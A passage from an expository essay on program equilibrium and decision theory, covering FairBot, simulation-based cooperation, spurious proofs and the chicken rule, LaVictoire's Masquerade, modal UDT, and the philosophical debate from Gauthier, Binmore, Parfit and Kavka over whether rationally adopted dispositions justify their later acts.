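| If I cooperate, the other cooperates | C | D | C | D | C |
| If I cooperate, the other defects (DIMCID) | D | C | D | D | D |
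| If I defect, the other defects | C | D | C | C | C |

When Oesterheld's program finds its proof, it cooperates, which makes the "if" part of its conditional true, so the conditional correctly describes the game that takes place. DIMCID and Filan's variant do the opposite of what their "if" parts describe. Those "if" parts are therefore false, and the conditionals are true whatever the opponent does.

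Oesterheld's program therefore uses a conditional about its own output, but it doesn't compare options. It never searches for a proof about what would happen if it defected, and it has no payoffs to compare.

### Simulating the opponent

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if two programs each run the other and copy the result, they enter the endless loop that led Howard to compare texts instead. Oesterheld's solution was to have the program cooperate with a small probability e without running its opponent. The rest of the time, the program simulates its opponent and copies the result.

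When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a probability e of ending the chain, so the chain eventually ends. This takes (1 − e)/e simulations on average, or 19 if e is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both real programs always cooperate.

If Ben submits the simulating program and Ana submits DefectBot, his program cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies her defection. On average, Ana earns

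5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is less than the 3 she would earn by cooperating whenever e is below 1/2. With e at 0.05, DefectBot earns only 1.2.

But e has to be lower still for two simulating programs to be an equilibrium, because Ana could also submit a program that defects only some of the time. Suppose hers cooperates with probability x, with fresh random numbers in each run. Ben's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)x, and Ana averages

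1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)x − (1 − e)x².

This payoff is 3 when x = 1, which is the maximum only if e is at most 1/3. With e at 0.4, for example, DefectBot would earn 2.6, but a program that cooperates five times out of six would earn slightly more than 3.

A smaller e weakens the incentive to deviate but lengthens the chain of simulations. Filan thought it wasteful for the programs to go back and forth so many times. Oesterheld replied that software could recognise the pattern and pick the length of the chain directly, without running each simulation. The rule is also slightly less safe than FairBot, since it cooperates with probability e against DefectBot and so gets an average payoff of 1 − e instead of 1.

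The simulating program runs its opponent on the actual input, so it doesn't suppose anything false about either program. It also cooperates with some programs that use proofs. If Ben submits the simulating program and Ana submits the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates", her program can easily find the proof, because Ben's program either cooperates outright or copies hers.

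### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

With three players, the simple version can fail to stop. A program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − e starts 2 − 2e new simulations on average. That is more than one when e is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply forever.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program reads a list of random numbers until it reaches one below e, and treats that number's position in the list as the current round of an imaginary repeated game. In the opening round, it acts without simulating anyone. In any later round, it simulates the earlier rounds by giving the programs shortened lists, then responds to what those programs did. The process ends because the simulations always work back to the opening round.

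If all the programs share one list of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point. This result is nearly the same as Tennenholtz's folk theorem, but it does not require the programs to have identical text. The shared list also lets the programs coordinate their random choices, which Tennenholtz's programs could not do.

If each program has its own list, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes. Suppose Ana's program defects with probability q. When Ben's program simulates it, the simulation returns a defection with probability of about q when e is small, but Ana's program may act differently in the real game. Cooper and colleagues show that an outcome can be an equilibrium for their programs only if no player gains from deviating with any probability q when the others detect and punish deviations this unreliably. The condition is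 also sufficient if deviating always lowers the player's payoff by at least a fixed positive multiple of q.

Mutual cooperation passes this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ben's program defects whenever it sees a defection, Ana averages

3(1 − q)² + 5q(1 − q) + q² = 3 − q − q²,

so any amount of defection costs her something.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness. In one example, three pirates receive 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, and any two of them can hire lawyers who hold everyone to 9. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain cooperation by threatening to hire the lawyers. But if simulation-based programs each have their own random numbers, a pirate can average at least 10 21/32 by defecting three quarters of the time, because the others can't reliably time their punishment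 to match the defection. Exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain without shared randomness is still unknown.

### Cooperation without logical counterfactuals

These programs support a simple argument that submitters can get cooperation without logical counterfactuals. Ana chooses her file by comparing what different files would earn against Ben's, which requires no impossible suppositions. Her file can compare texts, search for a proof or run a simulation without supposing that a program returns something it doesn't. Two CliqueBots, two FairBots, or two simulating programs with a small enough e cooperate in equilibrium.

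The argument shows that programs can cooperate without an answer to the fixed-output question, but it relies on rules that people wrote by hand for one game. Someone already knew that mutual cooperation was worthwhile and specified which action FairBot should look for. A person also has to decide what the simulating program does when it acts without simulating its opponent and how it responds to each action, and in larger games someone has to choose the punishments. Barasz and colleagues looked for a general sense in which one program of this kind could be the best, and ran into several obstacles. A program meant for unfamiliar games would have to work out from the payoffs what to aim for, which could mean ranking its own options.

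Suppose the base game changes so that mutual defection gives each player 4, while the other payoffs stay the same. Two FairBots still prove that they cooperate, so their submitters still earn 3 each. Ana could compare files, see that DefectBot now earns 4 against Ben's FairBot, and submit DefectBot instead. FairBot can't make the same adjustment, because its code contains no payoffs.

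## Programs that compare their own options while running

FairBot suits a submitter who knows the game will be the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis* (2012), Patrick LaVictoire describes a tournament whose entrants don't know what the games will be. Each submitter enters one program, which plays a series of one-on-one games. In every game, the program can read its opponent's code and the game's code, including the payoffs, but it can't remember earlier games or rewrite itself. The opponents include rival submitters' programs and test programs, such as ones that always cooperate and the predictor from Newcomb's problem. Copies of a submitter's program may also take part, but the submitter doesn't receive their winnings.

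This tournament supports an argument that choosing a program doesn't get rid of the fixed-output question:

1. A submitter who can't foresee the games has to submit a program that works out what to do from the payoffs.
2. To do this, the program has to compare its possible actions.
3. The program can read its own code, so it is comparing outputs of a known computation, and only one of those outputs is possible.

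If all three premises hold, the submitter has only passed the question to the program. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein draw a similar conclusion about any intelligent agent that is part of the environment it reasons about. They think a decision theory for such agents needs an account of logically impossible suppositions.

### How well the premises hold up

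The first premise holds if the payoffs can be any numbers, since no list of ready-made instructions could cover every game. But a program can respond to the payoffs very simply. LaVictoire first suggests playing a Nash equilibrium strategy, which at least prevents opponents from tricking the program into cooperating while they defect. This strategy wastes opportunities, though. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it plays each option a third of the time, so it only breaks even against an opponent that always plays Rock.

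The second premise is weaker. A CliqueBot can be written to play any game. If its opponent's text matches its own, it plays its part in whichever pair of actions has the highest total payoff, and otherwise it plays a Nash equilibrium strategy. It defects against its copies if mutual defection gives each player 4, an adjustment that FairBot couldn't make. Yet it only compares entries in a payoff table and never supposes that its own code returns a different output.

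That program still earns no more than an equilibrium payoff from a CooperateBot in many games, and it can't cooperate with FairBot. To do better, a program has to predict each opponent's action and respond to it. Suppose it proves that its opponent will play Rock. When it then ranks Paper above Scissors, it holds the opponent's action fixed while varying its own. This is one possible answer to the fixed-output question, even if the programmer never thought of it that way. It works well against Rock but badly against FairBot, whose action depends on what the program does. So the second premise is true of programs that respond to their opponents, which are the programs a submitter in this tournament would want.

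The third premise is hard to avoid. A program can reconstruct its own text even if nobody supplies it, as Howard's MIRROR does. Forbidding the program from proving anything about its own output may not work, because LaVictoire points out that such statements can be encoded as facts about numbers, and no program can recognise every encoding. A program that reasons about FairBot also has to reason about itself, because FairBot's action depends on that program.

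### Choosing by proof

The obvious procedure for such a program is what LaVictoire calls naive decision theory:

1. For each action, search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I return this action, the payoff is u".
2. If the search succeeds for every action, return the one with the largest u.
3. If it fails for some action, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

Slepnev's earlier agent needs less proof to act, since it takes the best payoff it has proved even if it has proved nothing about some of its options. LaVictoire includes the fallback because no program can correctly predict every other program.

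The worst result seems to be an equilibrium payoff. But the statements in step 1 are material conditionals, so they are true of every action the program doesn't return, whatever the value of u. Slepnev's argument that the consequences look consistent assumed that the agent couldn't prove what it would do. An agent that reasons about its own search for proofs can sometimes prove this.

### Taking five over ten

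Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and there is no other player. It ought to prove that taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 10, and then take the ten. Let S be a different statement:

*If the agent takes the five, it earns 5, and if it takes the ten, it earns 0.*

Suppose the agent acts on the first complete comparison that it proves, and that its search checks for a proof of S before it checks for the correct comparison. Then it takes the five:

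1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent finds this proof first. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the five.
3. The first half of S is then true by the rules of the game. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the ten.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. Lines 1 to 3 use only the agent's code and the rules of the game, so the agent's proof system can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, the proof system proves S.
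6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The proof of S is spurious, but it contains no mistake. The agent earns $5, and everything it has proved is true. FairBot cooperates with itself by the same kind of reasoning, in which a proof leads to an action that makes the proved statement true, but here the action is a bad one.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 proposal.) Slepnev's example uses two programs. The first searches only for a proof that taking the five pays 5 and that not taking it pays at most 5. The second checks every step of the proof it receives, then follows the proof's advice and takes the five.

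The argument depends on line 2. If the agent finds the correct comparison first, a proof of S no longer makes it take the five, and the argument fails. In the plain game the correct proof is very short, so an agent that tries the shortest proofs first should find it before a spurious one. Nesov doubted that anyone could make an agent find a spurious proof before a natural one unless the agent sabotaged itself.

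Slepnev showed how an agent might find a spurious proof by accident. If the game runs a long computation before it pays out the $10, the natural proof has to include that computation, but the spurious proof can leave it out because the agent never takes the ten. An agent that starts with whichever actions seem to have shorter proofs might then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0, the same agent would take the five for the same bad reason, although five would then be the correct choice.

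It is less clear whether a hostile game could fool an agent that searches strictly by length. LaVictoire credits a commenter called gRR with proving that it could. But one version of the proof, in the discussion of Slepnev's example, relies on an implication that Slepnev found a counterexample to.

LaVictoire notes that the agent can't prove a spurious conditional about the action it actually takes, because that conditional has a true "if" part. This suggests searching from the best payoff downwards. The agent first looks for any action that provably pays 10, and takes it if it finds one. It can't prove that taking the five pays 10, because it would then take the five and earn 5, making the proved statement false. It can prove that taking the ten pays 10, so it takes the ten. Spurious proofs that the ten pays 0 no longer matter, because the agent never needs to know what the other action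 pays.

### Defecting against FairBot for 1

Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot, which uses Peano arithmetic (PA). The agent's search has a limit, and FairBot can search far enough to check the agent's whole run. The agent needs two conditionals.

- *If I cooperate, I earn 3.* If the agent cooperates, a record of its run is a proof that it does. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
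- *If I defect, I earn 1.* If the agent defects, its run is a proof that it defects. FairBot could cooperate only if there were also a proof that the agent cooperates, and PA would then be inconsistent.

Proving the second conditional requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. The agent can use PA+1, which is PA with that assumption added as an axiom. (PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.) PrudentBot uses the same axiom for its test about DefectBot. An agent that proves both conditionals in PA+1 will cooperate and earn 3.

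But the five-and-ten argument also works here. Suppose the agent's search first reaches the comparison "if I defect, I earn 1, and if I cooperate, I earn 0".

1. Suppose PA+1 proves the comparison. The agent finds the proof and defects, because 1 is more than 0.
2. PA is consistent, so there is no proof that the agent cooperates. FairBot therefore defects, and the agent earns 1.
3. The first half of the comparison is then true, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't cooperate.
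4. PA+1 can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the comparison, provided that the agent's limit is large enough.

The agent defects and earns 1, although its submitter could have earned 3 by sending CooperateBot. Removing the consistency axiom wouldn't protect an agent that accepts lower bounds, because a defector in this game always earns at least 1. PA alone can therefore support the same argument for the statement "if I defect, I earn at least 1, and if I cooperate, I earn 0".

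LaVictoire considered a safer design, in which the agent proves only what its *opponent* will do after each action and looks up the payoffs in the table. No opponent seems able to trick this agent into cooperating with a defector, since defecting yields at least 1 in the table and cooperating with a defector gives 0. But the agent could still prove the spurious statement "if I cooperate, the other defects", and so defect against FairBot or its own copy. It also has to accept the table as given, because working out the payoffs from the game's code would again allow spurious proofs.

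### Taking any action it can prove it won't take

The best-known repair adds a rule at the start of the program. For each action, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take that action, and takes it at once if it finds such a proof. People call this playing chicken, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Suppose the five-and-ten agent has this rule and S has a proof. S implies that taking the ten pays 0, but the rules of the game imply that it pays 10. Taking the ten would lead to a contradiction, so the agent can prove that it doesn't take the ten. Once it finds that proof, the rule makes it take the ten. A proof of S now leads to the opposite action, so line 2 of the derivation fails. The spurious comparison about FairBot fails in the same way, because it conflicts with the provable fact that cooperating earns 3. The rule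 works only if the first search goes far enough to include the extra proof steps.

If the agent proved that it won't take an action, the rule would make it take that action, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound proof system can't prove anything false, so an agent with one never has to use the rule. In the discussion of *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov says the rule guarantees that the agent can't prove any of its actions impossible.

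The chicken rule doesn't block the kind of reasoning found in the Troll Bridge problem. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a game with the same structure, in which one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other always yields 5. An agent that takes the first action only if PA proves that it yields 10 ends up with 5, because such a proof would let PA prove its own consistency. The agent can also prove that the first action would yield 0, since it would take that action only if its proof system were inconsistent.

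### Masquerade

LaVictoire's program Masquerade works out how each of a few simpler programs, called masks, would do against its opponent. In effect, it compares choices of program while it is running, without using conditionals about its own output.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the masks are DefectBot and a version of FairBot. Masquerade proceeds as follows:

1. For each mask, search for a proof of what the mask and the opponent would do to each other.
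2. Pick the mask that earns the most. If it earns no more than mutual defection would, defect.
3. Otherwise, search for a proof that the opponent does to Masquerade what it would do to that mask. If there is one, play the mask's action. If not, defect.

Against CooperateBot, the DefectBot mask earns 5, so Masquerade defects. Against FairBot, the FairBot mask earns 3 and the DefectBot mask earns 1, so Masquerade cooperates if the check in step 3 succeeds. If the only masks were the constant ones, CooperateBot and DefectBot, two copies of the program would each find that the other defects against both masks, and both would defect.

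The check in step 3 links a result about a different program to the program that is playing. *Decision Theories, Part 3.5* considers a TrustingBot that omits this check. An opponent can cooperate with the FairBot mask and defect against TrustingBot itself. TrustingBot still cooperates, because its choice depends only on how the opponent treats its masks.

The first version of Masquerade failed for a reason that LaVictoire noticed only when trying to write out the proofs. It had a mask for every rule of the form "if I can prove that you do this, I do that". Showing that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot requires ruling out that some other mask would earn 5 against FairBot. No mask would, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector, but this conclusion relies on the soundness of FairBot's proof system, which the system can't prove about itself. Some pairs of masks were even harder to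 predict. Working out how FairBot and AntiFairBot, a mask that follows the same rule as ContrarianBot, play against each other takes a stronger proof system than either of them uses.

*Decision Theories, Part 3.75* repairs the program by restricting the masks to the two above and changing FairBot. The new FairBot searches PA for a proof that its opponent cooperates, then for a proof that its opponent defects. It repeats both searches in PA+1, and so on, and copies whichever action it proves first. Checking for cooperation first ensures that two of these FairBots cooperate instead of defecting, as two CupodBots do.

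The table shows the system that LaVictoire uses to prove each result.

| Result | Proof system |
|---|---|
| Two of the new FairBots cooperate | PA |
| The new FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| Masquerade defects against DefectBot | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and the new FairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
| Two Masquerades cooperate | PA+4 |

The second row needs PA+1 because PA can't rule out that the new FairBot would first find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Each later row needs a stronger system to establish what the searches in the rows above it will find. A reader questioned one step of the proof that Masquerade and FairBot cooperate, and Fallenstein supplied the missing argument.

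The behavior of OpportunisticBot, a simpler program that a commenter proposed, also depends mostly on search order. It first searches briefly for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise, it searches much longer for the same proof, and cooperates if it finds one. So it exploits simple cooperators and cooperates with its own copy, whose cooperation takes longer to prove.

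LaVictoire objected that a CooperateBot could get OpportunisticBot to cooperate by wasting time before cooperating itself. The commenter answered with a slow version of FairBot that cooperates with OpportunisticBot, whereas Masquerade, as written, and OpportunisticBot defect against each other. LaVictoire could accept that a program sometimes runs out of time, but didn't like one that would have done better with a shorter search.

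Masquerade can also miss a higher payoff. LaVictoire describes an opponent, StupidBot, that cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade and StupidBot cooperate with each other, so Masquerade earns 3. It would earn 5 if it had an extra clause that made it defect against StupidBot, but no mask both cooperates with FairBot and defects against StupidBot.

### When the opponent predicts the agent

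Provability logic, which studies statements about what a system can prove, gives exact results about agents that search from the best payoff downwards. Its idealised agents can search through all proofs. They don't need an explicit chicken rule, because if an agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best payoff, and it would take it.

For every game where the payoff depends only on the action, there is a sound proof system with which these agents get the best available payoff. Some fact determines which action leads to which payoff, and a strong enough system can prove it. The agent then proves that the best action leads to the best payoff, and it can't prove that any action does better, because that would be false. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, which shows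 that adding a strong enough consistency axiom to PA is sufficient. Fallenstein checked that the result should also hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

The proof system has to suit the game, though. For any particular agent, one can design a game that computes that agent's action and rewards every program that takes a different one. That agent always loses, although a simple program that always takes the other action would win. By the program-choice question, the submitter should have sent that simple program. By the fixed-output question, the agent could not have done better, because if it had returned the other action, the game would have computed that action instead and the agent would still have lost.

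FairBot falls outside the theorem because it responds to what it can *prove* about the agent. Since the searches are now unlimited, FairBot can't simply check the agent's run, which may depend on there being no proof of something. Suppose the agent goes through the payoffs from 5 down to 0, and for each payoff considers defecting before cooperating. It can't get FairBot to cooperate:

1. An inconsistent system proves everything. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would find a proof of the first statement on its list, "if I defect, I earn 5", and defect.
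2. PA can prove this about the agent. It follows that if PA could prove that the agent cooperates, it could prove its own consistency.
3. PA can't do that if it is consistent, so there is no proof that the agent cooperates, and FairBot defects.

The agent can earn at most 1. If it uses PA+1, it proves that FairBot will defect, so it defects and earns 1. If it uses only PA, it can prove that cooperating yields 0 but not that defecting yields 1. Since it acts on the only payoff it has proved, it cooperates and earns 0.

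Putting cooperation first on the list doesn't solve the problem. The agent would then defect if PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency, and PA can't rule out that case either.

A more general result uses a second opponent, which cooperates only if it can prove that the agent *defects*. No agent that decides by what it can prove gets both this opponent and FairBot to cooperate, even though CooperateBot succeeds with FairBot and DefectBot succeeds with the second opponent. This is because such an agent would take the same action in every game if PA were inconsistent, but the two opponents require different actions in that case. Stronger systems don't remove the difficulty. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that strengthens its axioms after every failed proof search, and finds that a program with a constant action can outperform it when the environment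 predicts what it will do.

The agent may be unable to tell from its own conditionals that it has chosen badly. Suppose the first option is worth 5, and the second is worth 0 if PA proves that the agent won't take it and 10 otherwise. A program that always takes the second option gets 10. The proof-searching agent using PA takes the first and gets 5, because it can prove that it would take the second option only if PA had proved that it wouldn't. It therefore calculates that the second option was worth 0 and that it made the best choice.

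In this game, it seems natural to say that the agent should have taken the second option, as the program-choice question implies. In the game that rewards doing the opposite of the agent, the fixed-output verdict seems fairer, since nothing that agent returned could have helped it. A proof search rates both alternatives as bad, so it doesn't distinguish a real obstacle from one that its own method creates.

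### Judging procedures by their results

A submitter such as Ana can reply that none of this requires her to answer the fixed-output question. Naive decision theory, an agent with a chicken rule and Masquerade are all programs she could submit. She can estimate which games and opponents her program will meet, work out what each candidate would earn, and submit the one that would earn the most. She only has to suppose that she sent a different file. The same comparison explains why some designs are worse than others. LaVictoire rejects TrustingBot because other programs exploit it, and the agent that takes $5 is a poor choice because one that takes $10 earns more.

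The reply is correct about how to choose between finished programs. But each candidate already contains a rule for evaluating the actions it won't take. One holds the opponent's action fixed, another acts on proved conditionals in a certain order, and Masquerade substitutes masks. Someone had to write those rules before Ana could compare them, and her results measure how well they do in the games she thought of. In LaVictoire's tournament she doesn't know the games, so she needs a reason to expect a rule to keep working in new ones.

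She can't avoid this by looking for a program that does best against everything. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program, there could be an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. The problem persists even among programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, which respond only to what they can prove about behaviour. If two such programs ever act differently against a third program of this kind, then some program of the same kind cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. One example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice. That is a reasonable basis for ignoring it, but it is a judgement about the world, which she can't reach just by comparing programs.

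Masquerade goes furthest towards replacing the fixed-output question, but its designer still had to choose the masks and decide when a mask's result applies to Masquerade itself. If Ana submits it, she accepts that "if I defected" will mean something like "if I were DefectBot, and you treated me the same way".

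## Does a good reason to submit a program justify what it then does?

Ana has a good reason to submit CliqueBot if Ben has submitted it too, because no other program would earn her more. A separate question is whether cooperating is rational once the programs are running and Ben's has already read hers. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a version of this question in which a person acquires a disposition (a settled tendency to act in a certain way) instead of submitting a program.

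The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma quotes an early example from David Hume. Suppose Ana's corn is ripe today and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they worked together on both harvests. But Ben expects Ana to stay at home tomorrow, once her own corn is in, so he doesn't help her today and both lose their harvests. If Ana could become someone who repays help, and Ben could see this, he would help her. Tomorrow she would then have her harvest already and would face a day's work for nothing more in return. Here is an argument that she should still do it:

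1. It was rational for Ana to adopt a disposition to repay help.
2. This disposition requires her to help Ben now.
3. It is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt.
4. Therefore, it is rational for Ana to help Ben now.

Most of the dispute is about line 3.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier defended line 3 in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that keeping agreements can be rational even for people who care only about their own payoffs. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, even if that means breaking an agreement. A constrained maximiser keeps an agreement if the others are likely enough to keep it too, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser.

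Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, reduces Gauthier's longer definition to a simple test for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates if cooperating has a higher expected payoff than mutual defection. If Ben will cooperate with probability x, Ana expects 3x from cooperating, and mutual defection would give her 1, so she cooperates when x is above 1/3. She ignores her expected payoff from defecting, 1 + 4x, which is always higher than 3x.

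Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and that a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. A constrained maximiser earns 3 with others of the same kind and 1 with everyone else, for an average of 1 + 2r. A straightforward maximiser always earns 1, so a constrained maximiser does better if there are any others to meet.

Gauthier thought that real people are only "translucent", so others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. His calculation for this case adds two probabilities:

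- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a straightforward maximiser recognises a constrained one without being recognised, and exploits them.

In all other meetings, both people defect and earn 1. With our payoffs, the averages are

constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 4rq,

so being constrained pays when

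p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4. If only a tenth is constrained, they average 0.98 and 1.08, so being straightforward is better. The two do equally well when a fifth of the population is constrained. Even when almost everyone is constrained, constraint does better only if successful recognition is more than twice as likely as exploitation.

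Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation, one of the possibilities the calculation leaves out, and examines which values the probabilities can take. He also objects that the argument may apply only to a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff discusses a similar complaint, that Gauthier requires people choosing actions to consider how others will respond but lets them choose dispositions as if everyone else's were fixed. A program equilibrium avoids part of this problem because each submitter's choice must be a best response to the other's.

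#### Waiting for each other

Mintoff also discusses a gap in Gauthier's account of how two constrained maximisers come to cooperate. Each cooperates if they expect the other to cooperate. If both know only this, neither can work out what the other will do. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with those they believe to be constrained maximisers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate property instead, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second.

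Programs can solve this problem. CliqueBot checks the other program for a particular text, which anyone can do without knowing what CliqueBot will do. FairBot does need evidence that the other program will cooperate, but Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots find it. The Stanford entry also describes a program by Peter Danielson that approximates constrained maximisation. It cooperates with CooperateBot and with itself, and defects against DefectBot. Lines 1 and 2 of the argument are therefore easier to defend for programs than for people, which leaves line 3 to examine.

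### Binmore's reply

Ken Binmore replied in *Playing Fair* (1994) that people who choose visible dispositions are playing a different game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player chooses between cooperating and defecting, and the other player can't respond to the choice. If each player first chooses a disposition that the other can see, the players have different options and the game has different equilibria. Cooperation may be rational in that larger game, but this doesn't make it rational in the original one.

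Binmore's suggestion led Howard to program games, but as Barasz and colleagues note, Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. These positions are consistent because a pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium of the program game, even though mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the base game.

Binmore also doubts that people can see each other's dispositions. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he uses the name "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" for the belief that they can, and observes that any newspaper contains many accounts of successful deceit. In laboratory experiments, slightly more than half of people cooperate when they first play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore thinks they are following habits from everyday life, where people meet repeatedly and can punish each other. In related experiments on contributing to a shared good, about 90% of people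 eventually contribute nothing.

This doubt about people doesn't apply to programs whose source code is on display, but the point about different games does, and it is correct as far as it goes. Gauthier (2015), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, himself describes defection as the choice that maximises a person's payoff "given the other person's choice". But Ana reaches her decision about Ben's harvest through the larger game, after her disposition has already earned her his help. Binmore answers that if she can still choose, she should do what the remaining game recommends, which is to stay at home. Gauthier would say that this ignores her reason for adopting the disposition. So Binmore shows that the larger game doesn't *prove* line 3, and a defender of line 3 has to argue for it separately.

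### Parfit on rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit accepts that people can have good reasons to acquire dispositions that will later lead them to act against their own interests, but he denies that this makes the later acts rational.

His main example takes place on a desert island, where Ana and Ben can each see the other's dispositions. Ben tries to make Ana his slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. She makes herself into someone who ignores threats, expecting him to see that threatening her is pointless. But in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She knows he will carry out the threat. Line 3 implies that it is rational for her to refuse and die.

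Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later made his view depend on whether acquiring the disposition had turned out well. Parfit then supposed that ignoring threats had already saved Ana's life once, so that acquiring the disposition was worthwhile overall. On Gauthier's revised view, she should still refuse. Parfit suggested that Gauthier could avoid this result by asking only whether having the disposition is good for her *now*. The table shows what each version requires, including when Ana could break a promise quickly and secretly.

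| When the disposition must be worthwhile | Ignoring threats has never helped | Ignoring threats once saved her life | She could secretly break a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she acquired it | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Keep it |
| Over her life as a whole | Hand over the coconut | Refuse and die | Keep it |
| At the time she acts | Hand over the coconut | Hand over the coconut | Break it |

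The last version gives sensible advice about the bomb, but it no longer supports keeping every agreement, which Gauthier wanted to justify. Being trustworthy helps Ana negotiate an agreement, but it may be only a burden by the time she has to keep it. Likewise, a program's trustworthiness may be only a burden once Ben's program has finished reading it.

In another example, which Parfit took from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and already knows its effects, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Taking the drug was rational, but it is very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was too.

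#### Does the act do any of the work?

Gauthier made another argument in a debate about nuclear deterrence. He thought that a country could rationally intend to retaliate in order to deter an attack, and that retaliating would then be rational if deterrence failed. David Lewis agreed about the intention but not about the retaliation. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires.

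Parfit replied that the policy works because of the disposition, and that the actions are only unwelcome side effects. If Ben deals with Ana because he can see that she is trustworthy, she already has his trust when she later keeps her promise. Keeping the promise leaves her worse off and doesn't earn her his trust.

This reply is stronger for some programs than for others. If Ben submits CliqueBot, the cooperation of Ana's program is a side effect in Parfit's sense, because the matching text is already enough to make CliqueBot cooperate. If Ben submits FairBot, Ana's policy succeeds only if her program cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

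Parfit could still say that the output doesn't *cause* Ben's program to cooperate, since FairBot reads the file before Ana's program acts. That is true, but his argument then depends on counting only the physical effects of an act. Someone who also counts what follows logically from the output doesn't need line 3. On that view, cooperating with FairBot is rational because it earns 3, while defecting earns 1.

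### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is about whether a reason to intend something is also a reason to do it. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

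You have an excellent reason to form the intention. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Kavka thought you would find it hard to form the intention because you can foresee this tonight. People can't intend to do something just because the intention would be profitable, since an intention to act depends on reasons for the act. Gauthier later argued that it is rational to drink, because you do better with a plan to drink that you carry out than with no such plan.

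Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $1,000. You get $999,000 if you pass the scan and drink, $1,000,000 if you pass and don't drink, and nothing if you fail and don't drink. If you fail and drink, you lose $1,000. Each payoff is $1,000 lower than the matching payoff in Newcomb's problem, with drinking in place of taking one box. The main difference is that you can check your bank account before you decide.

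Kavka's difficulty is about forming the intention, so for people it casts doubt on line 1 of the argument as well as line 3. It doesn't arise in the same way for a programmer, who can write "drink the toxin" without giving the program a reason to drink. A scanner that reads the code will find that the program drinks. If the program also contains an instruction to check whether drinking is still worthwhile, the scanner will find that too, and the billionaire won't pay.

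### When the program can reconsider

CliqueBot has no reasons of its own, so the only choice anyone makes is Ana's choice of which program to submit. Parfit argued that a person can be irrational even if they are causally unable to overcome a disposition. If nothing but their desires or dispositions stopped them from acting otherwise, then in the relevant sense they could have done so. That makes sense for someone with other aims that the disposition frustrates. CliqueBot has no other aims, so it is odd to ask whether its cooperation is rational, though we can ask whether Ana should have submitted it.

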